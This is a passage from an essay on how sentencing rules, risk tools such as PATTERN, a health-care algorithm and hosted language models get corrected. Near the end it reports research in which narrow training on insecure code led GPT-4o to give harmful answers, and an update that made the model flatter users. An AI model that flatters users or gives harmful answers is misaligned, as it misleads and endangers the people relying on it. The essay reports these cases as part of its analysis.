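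Neither study measured how long people actually spent in prison. The parole board had already evened out some of the judges' disagreements using its own grid, which served as a model for the Sentencing Guidelines. The Commission's first evaluation, which compared closely matched offenders, provides evidence of this. Among unarmed bank robbers with previous convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile sentences fell from 138 months to 26. The spread of sentences shrank in all eight groups of offenders it examined, but the spread of expected time in prison shrank by a statistically significant amount in only three. Part of the reform's effect was therefore to replace a correction that parole officials had been making out of public view.

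### After Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the Guidelines advisory. Two decisions in December 2007 loosened them further. *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to sentences outside the recommended range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to reject a guideline simply because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

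The law professor Ryan Scott studied ten judges in the Boston courthouse, where the court published the documents he needed. Yang (2013) summarizes his results in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* The judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges continued to sentence below the recommended range in about 16% of cases, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%.

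Ten judges in one building could easily be unusual, so Yang matched three sets of records to link more than 600,000 defendants across the country, from 2000 to 2009, to the judges who sentenced them. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, such a judge added 5.3 months. In the published version (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang also concludes that the disparity doubled.

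| Study and measure | Before the Guidelines | Mandatory Guidelines | Advisory Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: gap between two typical judges | 17% (4.9 months) | 11% (3.9 months) | |
| Hofer and colleagues: judge's share of variation, 9 cities | 2.32% (7.9 months) | 1.24% (7.6 months) | |
| Hofer and colleagues: the same, 41 cities | 2.40% (8.9 months) | 1.64% (9.7 months) | |
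| Yang: effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher | | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |

A rough conversion puts Yang's figures on the same scale as the earliest ones. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, or 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after *Kimbrough*. The average sentence in those years was around 50 months, so the average gap between two judges rose from about 6% of a sentence to about 12%. The studies cover different courts and use different methods, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Still, advisory Guidelines seem to have returned the gap to roughly its level in the early 1990s, not to the 17% of 1986.

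One reason may be habit. Yang found that judges who joined the bench after *Booker* followed the Guidelines less closely than colleagues who had worked under the mandatory system. The longer-serving judges kept to a rule that no longer bound them, whereas a program would stop applying a rule once someone deleted it from the code. Retraining people is slow, but what they learn can survive a change in the law, at least until they retire. Most judges did not want the mandatory system back. In a 2010 survey by the Commission, 75% said the advisory Guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory ones.

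Researchers have not settled whether the new freedom also hurt Black defendants. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that their sentences rose by two months relative to white defendants' sentences after *Booker*, about 4% of the average sentence. By contrast, Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, found a persistent racial gap but no evidence that it had grown. They followed cases from arrest onward, because comparing people with the same recommended range leaves out any bias in the charges and findings that produced the range. They also designed their test to separate the effect of *Booker* from existing trends. Such a test works best for sudden changes and could miss a gradual one, such as new judges replacing old ones. Yang did find a larger racial gap among judges who arrived after *Booker*.

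### Prosecutors, and equal harshness

Many critics of the Guidelines argued that discretion had only moved from judges to prosecutors, because under a fixed grid the sentence depends largely on the charge and the facts the prosecution presents. Anderson and colleagues give the example of one prosecutor who brings a charge with a ten-year minimum, while another would charge the same person in a way that leads to five. Before 1987, the judge could make up for the difference. Police officers gained influence too, since an undercover agent can raise the offense level by asking a dealer for a larger quantity of drugs. Practice also varied widely from place to place. In 1994, judges in Connecticut reduced 8.5% of sentences because the prosecutor vouched for the defendant's help, compared with 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania.

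None of the comparisons between judges would detect this, because the judges in one courthouse receive their cases by lottery from the same prosecutors, and a severe prosecutor raises every judge's average alike. The gap between judges could have fallen from 17% to 11% while the overall effect of chance on sentences stayed the same or grew.

The Guidelines probably did shift power to prosecutors, but prosecutors already chose the charges before 1987, and much of their new leverage came from mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress wrote and the Commission could not alter. If discretion only moves from one official to another, *Booker* should have taken it from prosecutors when it returned it to judges. Yang's evidence suggests that it did not. Prosecutors seem to have begun using mandatory minimums more or less often depending on which judge had the case.

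The other objection is that a rule can treat everyone equally badly. Anderson and colleagues measured the gap as a percentage of the average sentence, so doubling every sentence would leave it unchanged. The average sentence in their records rose from 24 months in 1982–85 to 38 in 1992–93, and time in prison must have risen by more. Hofer and colleagues write that judges used to expect parole to take one-third to two-thirds off a sentence, so an average of 24 months meant about 8 to 16 months in prison. Without parole, a prisoner could earn at most 13% off for good behavior, so an average of 38 months meant about 33 months in prison.

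The Guidelines were not the only cause. The average had reached 29 months before they took effect, and Congress had ordered sentences near the maximum for repeat offenders in addition to the drug minimums. But this kind of severity is easier to correct in one respect, because it is set out in a published table that everyone can see and a single vote can change for everyone. The law on crack cocaine shows how much this helps.

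### The crack ratio

In October 1986 Congress tied minimum sentences for drug trafficking to the weight of the drug. Five grams of crack cocaine carried a minimum of five years in prison, the same as 500 grams of powder cocaine. The ten-year minimum began at 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda and water, and Congress believed it was far more dangerous than powder. The Commission then applied the 100-to-1 ratio throughout its drug table, although the statute set only those two thresholds. Most of the people federal courts sentenced for crack were Black.

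The Commission's own research led it to oppose the ratio. In February 1995 it reported to Congress that the difference between the drugs could not justify such different sentences, and that spring it voted four to three to treat them alike in the Guidelines. Congress passed a law to block the change, the first time it had rejected one of the Commission's amendments. The Commission recommended smaller ratios in 1997 and 2002, but Congress did not change the law.

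In 2007 the Commission lowered the offense levels for crack by two, which it could do without Congress. For a first offender with five grams, the level fell from 26 to 24 and the guideline range from 63–78 months to 51–63. But only Congress could change the five-year minimum in the statute. Unless an exception applied, the lowest lawful sentence was still 60 months, so most of the new range was unavailable to the judge.

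The courts took the next step a month later, in Kimbrough v. United States (2007). Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty to crack, powder and firearm offenses. The Guidelines recommended 228 to 270 months, but would have recommended 97 to 106 if all his cocaine had been powder. The trial judge thought the crack ratio unjust and gave him 180 months, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The same discretion that doubled the gap between judges also made sentencing easier to correct on this point, because it let some judges stop applying a rule that the Commission had been criticizing for twelve years.

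Congress finally changed the ratio in the Fair Sentencing Act of August 2010, which raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams. The new ratio of about 18 to 1 was a compromise that still treats crack much more severely. The Act did not help people who had already been sentenced. The First Step Act of December 2018, which also led to PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool, allowed judges to apply the 2010 thresholds to those older sentences.

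| Event | Date | Years since the 1986 law |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's first report against the ratio | February 1995 | 8 |
| First reduction in the guideline ranges | November 2007 | 21 |
| Congress changes the ratio | August 2010 | 24 |
| Relief from the old minimums | December 2018 | 32 |

The eight years to the first report are close to OxRec's seven. The long delay came after the report, before the people with authority to correct the error voted to do so, and it had nothing to do with whether the decision-makers were human. The error was a number in a statute. If courts had used a program to calculate sentences, it would have contained the same number, and although a programmer could have replaced it in a minute, nobody would have had permission to do so until 2010.

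Redress was easier for people sentenced for crack offenses than it would have been for people who had drawn a harsh judge. The Commission could find the crack cases because its files recorded the drug. Nobody can list the defendants whom another judge would have sentenced more lightly, and the 1984 reforms did nothing for them. The Commission made its 2007 amendment retroactive, and judges then shortened more than 16,000 crack sentences. In the first year of the First Step Act, they shortened about 2,400 more, by an average of nearly six years.

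For many others the relief came too late. With the full reduction for good behavior, a ten-year sentence lasts about 8.7 years, so anyone who began one before April 2010 would have finished it by the time the First Step Act passed in December 2018. That group includes everyone who got the old ten-year minimum except those who began serving it in the last four months before Congress changed the law. The Act could therefore do little except for people with longer terms. It also excluded some people convicted of the smallest offenses. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a man with about four grams of crack did not qualify, because his offense had been too small to carry one of the minimums that Congress had changed.

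### How the Guidelines change

Changing a guideline is much easier than changing a statute, because an amendment takes effect unless Congress stops it. The Commission has to send its amendments to Congress by May 1, and they normally take effect on November 1 of the same year. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026), the Commission published its first proposals for the latest set on December 19, 2025, and more in February, held public hearings in February and March, and submitted the final text on April 30, 2026. It printed a reason for each amendment, and the process takes about ten and a half months from first proposal to effective date. Law360's *Why Wait?* reports that lawyers persuaded some courts to take the coming changes into account before November.

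The Commission can work this way because it collects records of judges' sentences. For the 2026 amendments, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) examined how often courts had used each of the 298 specific details that can raise or lower an offense level, and it deleted 26 that hardly ever applied. *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2019) compared judges in the same city by how far their sentences were, on average, above or below the bottom of the recommended range. If one judge averages 10% below the bottom of the range and the city as a whole averages 20% below, the judge is relatively harsh, whatever mix of crimes came up that year.

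Outsiders have had a harder time. Hofer and colleagues describe the federal judiciary's long-standing policy against releasing computer records that identify the judge. The policy forced one early researcher to copy the information from court files by hand and limited the study to three districts. Anderson and colleagues had to promise not to disclose data about particular judges, so they could not name the court offices they had studied. The judiciary let researchers measure the average error but made it difficult to trace error to individual judges, which is a milder version of the problem outside auditors have with a vendor's program.

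Appeals correct the system one disputed case at a time. In the Moon Seals case, twelve appeal judges sat together to decide how a court should resentence someone who has broken the terms of probation, and they replaced the method their court had prescribed in 2022. Every federal trial judge in the six states under that court must now follow the new method. An appeal can spread a correction about as widely as a software update does, but somebody first has to lose a case and have the time and lawyers to appeal.

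A large number of past cases can be an argument against correcting a sentencing rule. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard a challenge to judges' deference to the Commission's commentary, the explanatory notes that accompany the Guidelines. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, some justices wondered whether a ruling for the defendant would lead thousands of others to ask for new sentences. Earlier that year the Court had limited another route to relief by ruling that prisoners seeking early release on compassionate grounds cannot rely on later cuts to mandatory minimums, as Law360's *Top Court Turns Away Sentencing Disparity Appeal* explains. When Congress shortens a penalty only for future cases, people already sentenced mostly have to serve the old one.

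### Three years without a quorum

The Commission has seven voting members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and it needs four votes to amend the guidelines. At the start of 2019 it fell below four members. Its staff kept collecting data and publishing reports, but the Commission could not change a guideline. For part of that time, Judge Charles Breyer was the only commissioner. Law360's *Biden's Inaction Keeps Justice Reform Group Sidelined* pointed out that Congress was then considering four bills that would have told the Commission to revise its guidelines, which it could not have done without a quorum. The Senate confirmed seven new members in August 2022, which restored a quorum after more than three years, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Acting Chair Judge Charles Breyer, Incoming Chair Judge Carlton W. Reeves Applaud* (2022).

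The vacancy began only weeks after the First Step Act gave prisoners the right to ask a judge directly for compassionate release. Previously, the prison authorities had to ask for them. The Commission's policy statement still described the old procedure. When thousands of sick and elderly prisoners applied during the pandemic, judges had to decide whether the outdated statement bound them, and courts in different parts of the country did not all agree. The Commission's revised statement took effect in November 2023, almost five years after the Act. Everyone knew what was wrong with the old statement, and correcting it required no research, but the Commission needed four voting members to change it.

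Since then the Commission has amended the Guidelines every year. In 2025 it revised several parts of the drug guidelines (Kim, 2025, *Summary of the 2025 Drug Offenses Amendment by the U.S. Sentencing Commission*). According to Resch (2026) in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, the Commission approved seven amendments in April 2026, including new rules for people convicted on several counts at once.

One of the seven corrected an error that inflation had caused. In fraud and theft cases the offense level depends on the loss in dollars, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment was the first in over a decade to adjust those amounts for inflation. Under the previous table, a loss of more than $95,000 added eight levels and a loss of more than $150,000 added ten. Suppose prices rise by 35%. A thief who takes goods worth $120,000 at the start gets eight extra levels, and one who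 takes the same goods at the end, when they cost $162,000, gets ten. For a first offender who would otherwise be at level 20, the two additional levels raise the bottom of the range from 33 months to 41. The sentence gets longer because the dollar amounts stay the same while prices go up, even if no judge becomes harsher and nobody votes for longer sentences. For more than three of the years without an adjustment, the Commission could not have changed the amounts.

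## Repairing a model or a coded rule

Once somebody with authority has chosen a new dollar limit, a programmer can put it into benefits software in minutes. A careful repair takes longer. The programmer first reruns a case that came out wrong to confirm that the fault recurs, then looks for the cause, which may be a wrong target, wrong data or wrong code. After making the change, the programmer reruns old cases, including those that used to come out right, to check whether the change has altered them. The new version should go to every office only after these checks.

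Even simple rules need that rerun, because faults can hide each other, as two of OxRec's did.

### A wrong target

Impact Pro, the UnitedHealth Group health-care program that Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their colleagues studied, had no known mistake in its code. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates cited in the study's opening pages, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course material, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the study, the program automatically put patients forward for extra care if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients who scored from the 55th to the 96th percentile, the decision depended partly on their doctors.

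The researchers compared the scores with medical records. If the score measured a patient's need for care, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost", Government Technology reported. That was true, but the problem was that the model predicted cost rather than need. Testing only how well it predicted cost would not have revealed this.

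The manufacturer reproduced the fault in its own national records, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The repair was to predict health as well as cost, which cut the excess to 7,758. This is the "84% reduction in bias" quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. (Chicago Booth's figure, given earlier, is 86%.)

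Somebody still had to decide what to predict instead of cost, and no statistical test can settle that. The patients with the most illnesses may not be the ones who would benefit most from extra care. A count of diagnosed illnesses also depends on how often people see a doctor, so the new target may have some of the same problem as cost.

On October 25, 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Although this is the best-known example of an easily repaired algorithm, there seems to be no published account of how many hospitals installed a revised version or whether more Black patients then got into the care programs. The 84% comes from a test on stored records.

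### Why changing one weight changes the others

Changing the target means estimating the whole formula again. So does a much smaller edit, such as removing one question, because a statistical method sets all the weights together.

Suppose the true risk of reoffending is 20%, plus 10 percentage points for anyone under 30 and 20 points for anyone with a previous conviction. Half the population is under 30. Of the younger half, 70% have a previous conviction, compared with 30% of the older half. The average risk is therefore 20 + 10 + 14 = 44% for the younger half and 20 + 6 = 26% for the older half. Now suppose the law forbids asking about convictions.

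| Prediction without the conviction question | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Question deleted, other weights kept | 30% | 20% |
| The same, plus 10 points for everybody | 40% | 30% |
| All weights estimated again | 44% | 26% |

Adding a constant makes the overall average right but leaves each group wrong by four points. OxRec's developers took this kind of shortcut with migration background. Estimating the weights again raises the weight for youth from 10 points to 18, because youth now partly stands in for a conviction. In general, if *b*₁ is the weight of the item that stays, *b*₂ the weight of the item that goes, and *d* the difference in how common the second item is between people with and without the first, then

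new weight = *b*₁ + *b*₂ × *d* = 10 + 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 18

Re-estimating the model makes the best use of the remaining facts, but it cannot replace the lost one. A young person without a conviction has a true risk of 30% but now gets an estimate of 44%.

Bad data can distort weights in the same way. If clerks had recorded convictions at random, the records would have had no predictive value, and the method would again have given youth 18 points. Those weights would still be wrong if the clerks then began recording convictions correctly. Something like this happened in American federal prisons.

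### PATTERN

The First Step Act of 2018 gave the Justice Department 210 days to produce a tool for estimating each federal prisoner's risk of reoffending, and a government shutdown used up some of that time. The department produced PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. PATTERN scores each prisoner on two scales, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending, with separate versions for men and women. Each scale adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record, misconduct in prison and courses completed. The total on each scale puts the prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high category, and the higher of the two categories counts.

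The category affects how soon a prisoner can leave. Prisoners with eligible offenses earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programs. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments earn 15 days, which adds about two months of credit per year of participation.

The Bureau of Prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020. That fall two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, examined the data and code for the yearly review that the Act requires. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes what they found.

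Some of the errors were misprints in the scoring instructions. For example, a woman with the longest type of criminal record got 20 points for it on the violence scale instead of the 10 points in the developers' analysis. If her other points added up to zero, the misprint moved her from low risk to medium. Errors like this are as easy to repair as a wrong number in a coded rule. The Bureau replaced the figures and reassessed the 1,745 people whose category changed, about 1.3% of its prisoners.

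Other errors were in the data the developers had used to estimate the weights. They had used prisoners' ages at release, although staff score age at the time of the assessment. They had counted taking part in a program as completing it. They had also treated every day of work in the prison industries as a separate work program, so a man who worked there for two days fell into the top category. Prison staff scored these items according to the published descriptions, so the Bureau was applying the weights to data defined differently from the data used to estimate them.

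No one could repair this by editing a single line. PATTERN's developers used boosted regression, which builds a formula in many small steps and drops items that add little. The formula's weights depend on each other, much as in the example above. When the consultants corrected the data and ran the method again, 37 of the 60 weights (15 items on each of four scales) changed. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) presents the finished version 1.3, which also drew on better data sources. On the scale for any reoffending by men, only some of the highest and lowest possible points changed.

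| Item | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 26 years old | 35 | 35 |
| Longest criminal record | 40 | 40 |
| Recent or serious escape | 6 | 9 |
| Two or more work programs | −2 | −2 |
| Eleven or more other programs | −8 | −12 |
| No need for drug treatment | −9 | −6 |
| High school diploma | −4 | −2 |

The data on work programs had been badly wrong, yet the points for them stayed the same, while the points for a diploma fell by half. Nobody could have predicted this from the list of errors.

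### Who changed category

To measure the effect, the consultants and the Bureau's researchers separately scored all 130,669 people in custody on November 28, 2020, using version 1.2 and a provisional version 1.3. The category changed for 14,170 of them, or 10.8%. Of these, 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium risk, where the extra credit begins. The new version moved 2,893 of them below that line and 2,585 above it, so the repair would have taken a benefit away from almost as many people as it helped. Comparing only the number of prisoners in each group would have shown a difference of about 300.

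The usual test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. On the ranking measure described earlier for OxRec, the scale for any reoffending by men scored 0.79 with version 1.2 and 0.78 with version 1.3. The two versions ranked people about equally well overall but differed on about one in ten of them. For a prisoner near a cutoff, the category depended partly on which of two comparably accurate formulas the Bureau used. That weakens the case for counting all 14,170 as corrected errors. Still, version 1.2 broke the Bureau's promise to score people with a formula estimated from the facts it named.

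The National Institute of Justice argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had stopped prisoners from completing programs. But the Bureau had also used the risk score as one of several factors in choosing prisoners for home confinement during the pandemic. The review does not report how many of those choices a correct score might have changed.

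Staff arithmetic was a bigger source of wrong categories. Staff were filling in PATTERN by hand, and when the Bureau's researchers compared the results with a computer's, more than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level. Most of the mismatches came from complicated items, such as misconduct reports and programs. Staff had entered only the final category in the computer, not the points for each item, so the researchers had to collect paper forms to find out what had gone wrong. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, and each prisoner got a new score at the next scheduled review. Retraining staff at every federal prison to add more carefully would surely have taken longer and worked less well.

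The statistical repair was slower. The first edition of the January 2021 review promised to reassess all 14,170 people, but a revised edition limited the promise to the 1,745 affected by misprints, because the attorney general had not approved version 1.3. The Department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, about a year and a half after the consultants found the errors. Until then, the Bureau used version 1.2 with the misprints corrected but the faulty weights still in place.

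The attorney general also moved the cutoffs, which for some people mattered more than the new weights. One example is a 35-year-old man with a diploma, no drug problem, no violence or misconduct, no completed courses and a middling criminal record (seven to nine points under the Sentencing Guidelines). Version 1.2 gave him 21 + 24 − 4 − 9 = 32 points for any reoffending, which was medium risk. Version 1.3 raises his score to 21 + 24 − 2 − 6 = 37. The consultants' proposed cutoffs would have kept him at medium, but the attorney general raised the top of the low category from 32 to 39, so he is now low risk. That change was a decision about how much risk to accept in return for letting more people earn the extra credit, and no statistical finding required it.

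### The disparities that remain

The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), tested version 1.3 on 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The tool's accuracy over one, two and three years ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 on the same measure, a good result for a tool of this type. But the same score meant different risks for different groups. The reviews compare each group's reoffending with that of white people of the same sex who had the same score. A negative number in the table means that the group reoffended less than those white people, so the tool overestimated its risk relative to theirs. The figures are percentage points on the scales for any reoffending.

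| Fiscal year of release | Black men | Hispanic men | Native American men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +13.7 | −5.8 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | −3.6 | +15.3 | −7.1 |
| 2017 | −3.0 | −3.2 | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| 2019 | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −7.9 |

The first figure for Black men could be due to chance, but the later ones could not, and the trend is getting worse. On the violence scale the error is in the opposite direction, and Black men reoffended about five points more than white men with the same score. The consultants found much the same pattern in version 1.2, so the repair neither caused nor removed these differences.

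Better data might reduce some of them. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police network, which would make the criminal records of Native American prisoners look shorter than they are. PATTERN also counts a new arrest as reoffending, even if no conviction follows. If police arrest innocent people from some groups more often, the tool has a problem similar to the health-care program's, because it uses arrests to measure crime as that program used cost to measure illness. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions instead. At the time of the 2024 review, it was not known when the results would be ready.

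Removing suspect questions has a mixed record. Before version 1.2, the Department dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender because it believed they worsened racial disparities. In an essay reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus note that the number of previous offenses can also reflect biased policing. Designers who want to use only facts untainted by bias may have to discard nearly all of them.

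A more direct fix would be to adjust the score by race. For the men released in 2014–15, the National Institute of Justice calculated that subtracting 1.4 points from Black men's scores and 13.5 from Asian men's, and adding 15.2 to Native American men's, would bring their predictions into line with those for white men. Two prisoners with identical records would then get different scores because of their race. American law rarely allows a government to do that, and many people would think it unfair even if it made the predictions more accurate.

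### Why no formula can satisfy every definition of fairness

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was biased because it raised more false alarms about Black defendants than about white ones. Other researchers answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true of the same tool.

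Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *V* the share of those rated medium or high risk who do, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses by rating them minimum or low. The tool correctly flags *p* × (1 − *M*) of the group. Since these people are a share *V* of everyone it flags, it wrongly flags *p* × (1 − *M*) × (1 − *V*)/*V*. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate, *F*:

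*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

If two groups have the same *V* and *M* but different values of *p*, they must have different values of *F*. The only exceptions are a tool that never raises a false alarm and one that flags nobody who reoffends. Designers can equalize the false alarm rates, but then a medium or high rating will mean different things for the two groups, or the tool will miss a larger share of reoffenders in one of them.

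This conflict explains only about a quarter of PATTERN's gap. Among men released in fiscal 2019 who did not reoffend, the scale for any reoffending had rated 41% of the Black men and 19% of the white men medium or high risk, a gap of 22 percentage points. Within three years, 50% of all the Black men released and 43.2% of all the white men had reoffended. For white men, *V* was 0.72 and *M* was 0.37. If both had been the same for Black men, the formula gives a false alarm rate of 1 × 0.39 × 0.63, or about 25%. The difference in reoffending therefore accounts for about six of the 22 points. The other 16 come from the tool's less accurate predictions for Black men and from the shared cutoffs, which flag more of them. A better model or another cutoff might reduce those 16 points. The other six will remain as long as the recorded rates of reoffending differ, unless officials accept inequality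 on one of the other measures.

Officials therefore have to choose which kind of equality matters most, just as the parole board discussed earlier had to weigh needless detentions against crimes. The National Institute of Justice prioritizes making the same score mean the same risk. Three consecutive reviews found that PATTERN falls short of that standard, and in August 2024 the Institute was still looking for a way to fix the problem.

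### Language models that a vendor hosts

PATTERN's formula fits on two pages, so anyone can compare its versions line by line. An institution using a language model that runs on a vendor's computers can compare only the answers that different versions give. It can try to correct a fault by rewriting the model's instructions, training the model further if the vendor allows it, or moving to a new version.

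Suppose a benefits office uses such a model to summarize appeal files, and some summaries leave out medical letters that arrived late. Even reproducing the fault takes some work, because the model can summarize the same file differently each time. If it leaves out a letter in one run out of 50, the office needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault again.

The easiest repair is to instruct the model to list every document with its date before writing the summary. A staff member can add this instruction in a minute and remove it just as quickly. However, a language model does not follow instructions as reliably as a computer executes code. It may follow the instruction for most files but not for a few, or devote so much of the summary to dates that it omits something else.

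Further training adjusts the model's weights using examples of good summaries. The problem of joint estimation then returns on a much larger scale, because every task uses the same billions of weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. They deliberately chose bad training examples, so an office teaching a model to write better summaries should expect milder side effects. But the experiment shows that narrow training can change behavior far outside its subject.

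A new version from the vendor can have the same kind of side effect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later, because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. The episode also shows that a vendor can undo a mistake faster than any court system could change how its judges behave. OpenAI restored the earlier behavior for hundreds of millions of people within days.

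An office can guard against new faults by running every new version on a set of old files with answers that staff have checked. If a new fault affects one file in 200, a set of 600 files has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Somebody has to read all 600 summaries, though, and will probably notice only the kinds of fault they are looking for.

Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, so that its behavior does not change without warning, but only until the vendor retires that version. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to software developers as a preview in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April, and withdrew it in July. That was unusually soon, but a check like PATTERN's, which follows people for three years after they leave prison, would still outlast many versions of a hosted model. Even the 2024 review of PATTERN covered only people who had left prison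 before the tool came into use.

The office can test the replacement on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. This is a fair test of summaries, but it may overstate how well the model predicts, because a newer model may have learned how some of those cases ended from news reports or published judgments. The replacement will often be better overall, but the office has to find out again where it fails.

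Retiring a model also makes its old errors harder to trace. The consultants could calculate how two versions of PATTERN would have rated each of 130,669 prisoners because they had both formulas and the Bureau had kept the data. Once a vendor has switched off a hosted model, the benefits office can still read the summaries it saved, but it cannot put the missing letter back in the file and test whether the old model would have mentioned it. The office could run that test with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer lets others download, if it had kept a copy along with the instructions and settings it used.

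## Whether a corrected score changes the decision

When the Bureau of Prisons corrects a prisoner's PATTERN category, the rate at which the prisoner earns credit can change too, because the law ties that rate to the category. Most tools' scores have no such legal effect. A bail judge or probation worker sees the score and then decides, so correcting it helps only if that person takes it into account. But officials who rely heavily on a score are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

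### One point in Kentucky

Kentucky has used a scoring formula since 1976 to estimate whether defendants will miss court or commit another crime before trial. The version in use from March 2011 to July 2013, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), had twelve questions. A pending criminal case added seven points, for example, and the lack of a verified means of support added one. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the category but not the points.

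In the months before June 2011, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail (a deposit required before release). The legislature then recommended no money bail for everyone in both categories but left judges free to refuse. The risk formula stayed the same, so the economist Alex Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

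A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a previous misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified means of support (1) scores 14, which is high risk. If a pretrial officer then confirms that the defendant has a job, the score falls to 13, below the high-risk cutoff, and the law recommends release without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that judges granted such release to 16% of defendants with 14 points, and that crossing the cutoff to 13 raised the rate by 12.7 percentage points. Correcting the score would therefore change the decision for about one such defendant in eight. This estimate may be slightly high, because defendants just above the cutoff also had more felony convictions than those just below it. Before the law took effect, a correction changed only the risk category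 the judge heard, and it raised the release rate by 6.5 percentage points, or about one defendant in fifteen.

Albright thinks the recommendation worked by shifting blame. Judges may read in the newspaper about a violent crime committed by somebody they released, but they never find out that somebody they detained was harmless. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame. The best evidence for this comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk without being shown the category, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 points. If Albright is right, rewording the advice attached to a score can change more decisions than making the score more accurate.

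The effect on who stayed in jail was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised Kentucky's pretrial release rate by 37 points, but it rose by only 4. Many defendants had presumably been paying their bail anyway. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that even these gains eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges can be just as resistant when the advice comes from people. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from their pretrial department's release recommendations up to 66% of the time.

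In a March 2024 draft of the same paper, Albright also found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with similar scores had been released at similar rates. Most of the difference came from which judge had the case. When Albright's model let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial gap in that effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, and nobody has established why. The 2025 version concentrates on the overall effect and leaves race out of its abstract and outline, so these figures deserve some caution.

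If these estimates are right, removing every racial difference from the scores would probably have left most of the racial gap in money bail in place. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, purely because they had higher scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

### Virginia's judges and the young

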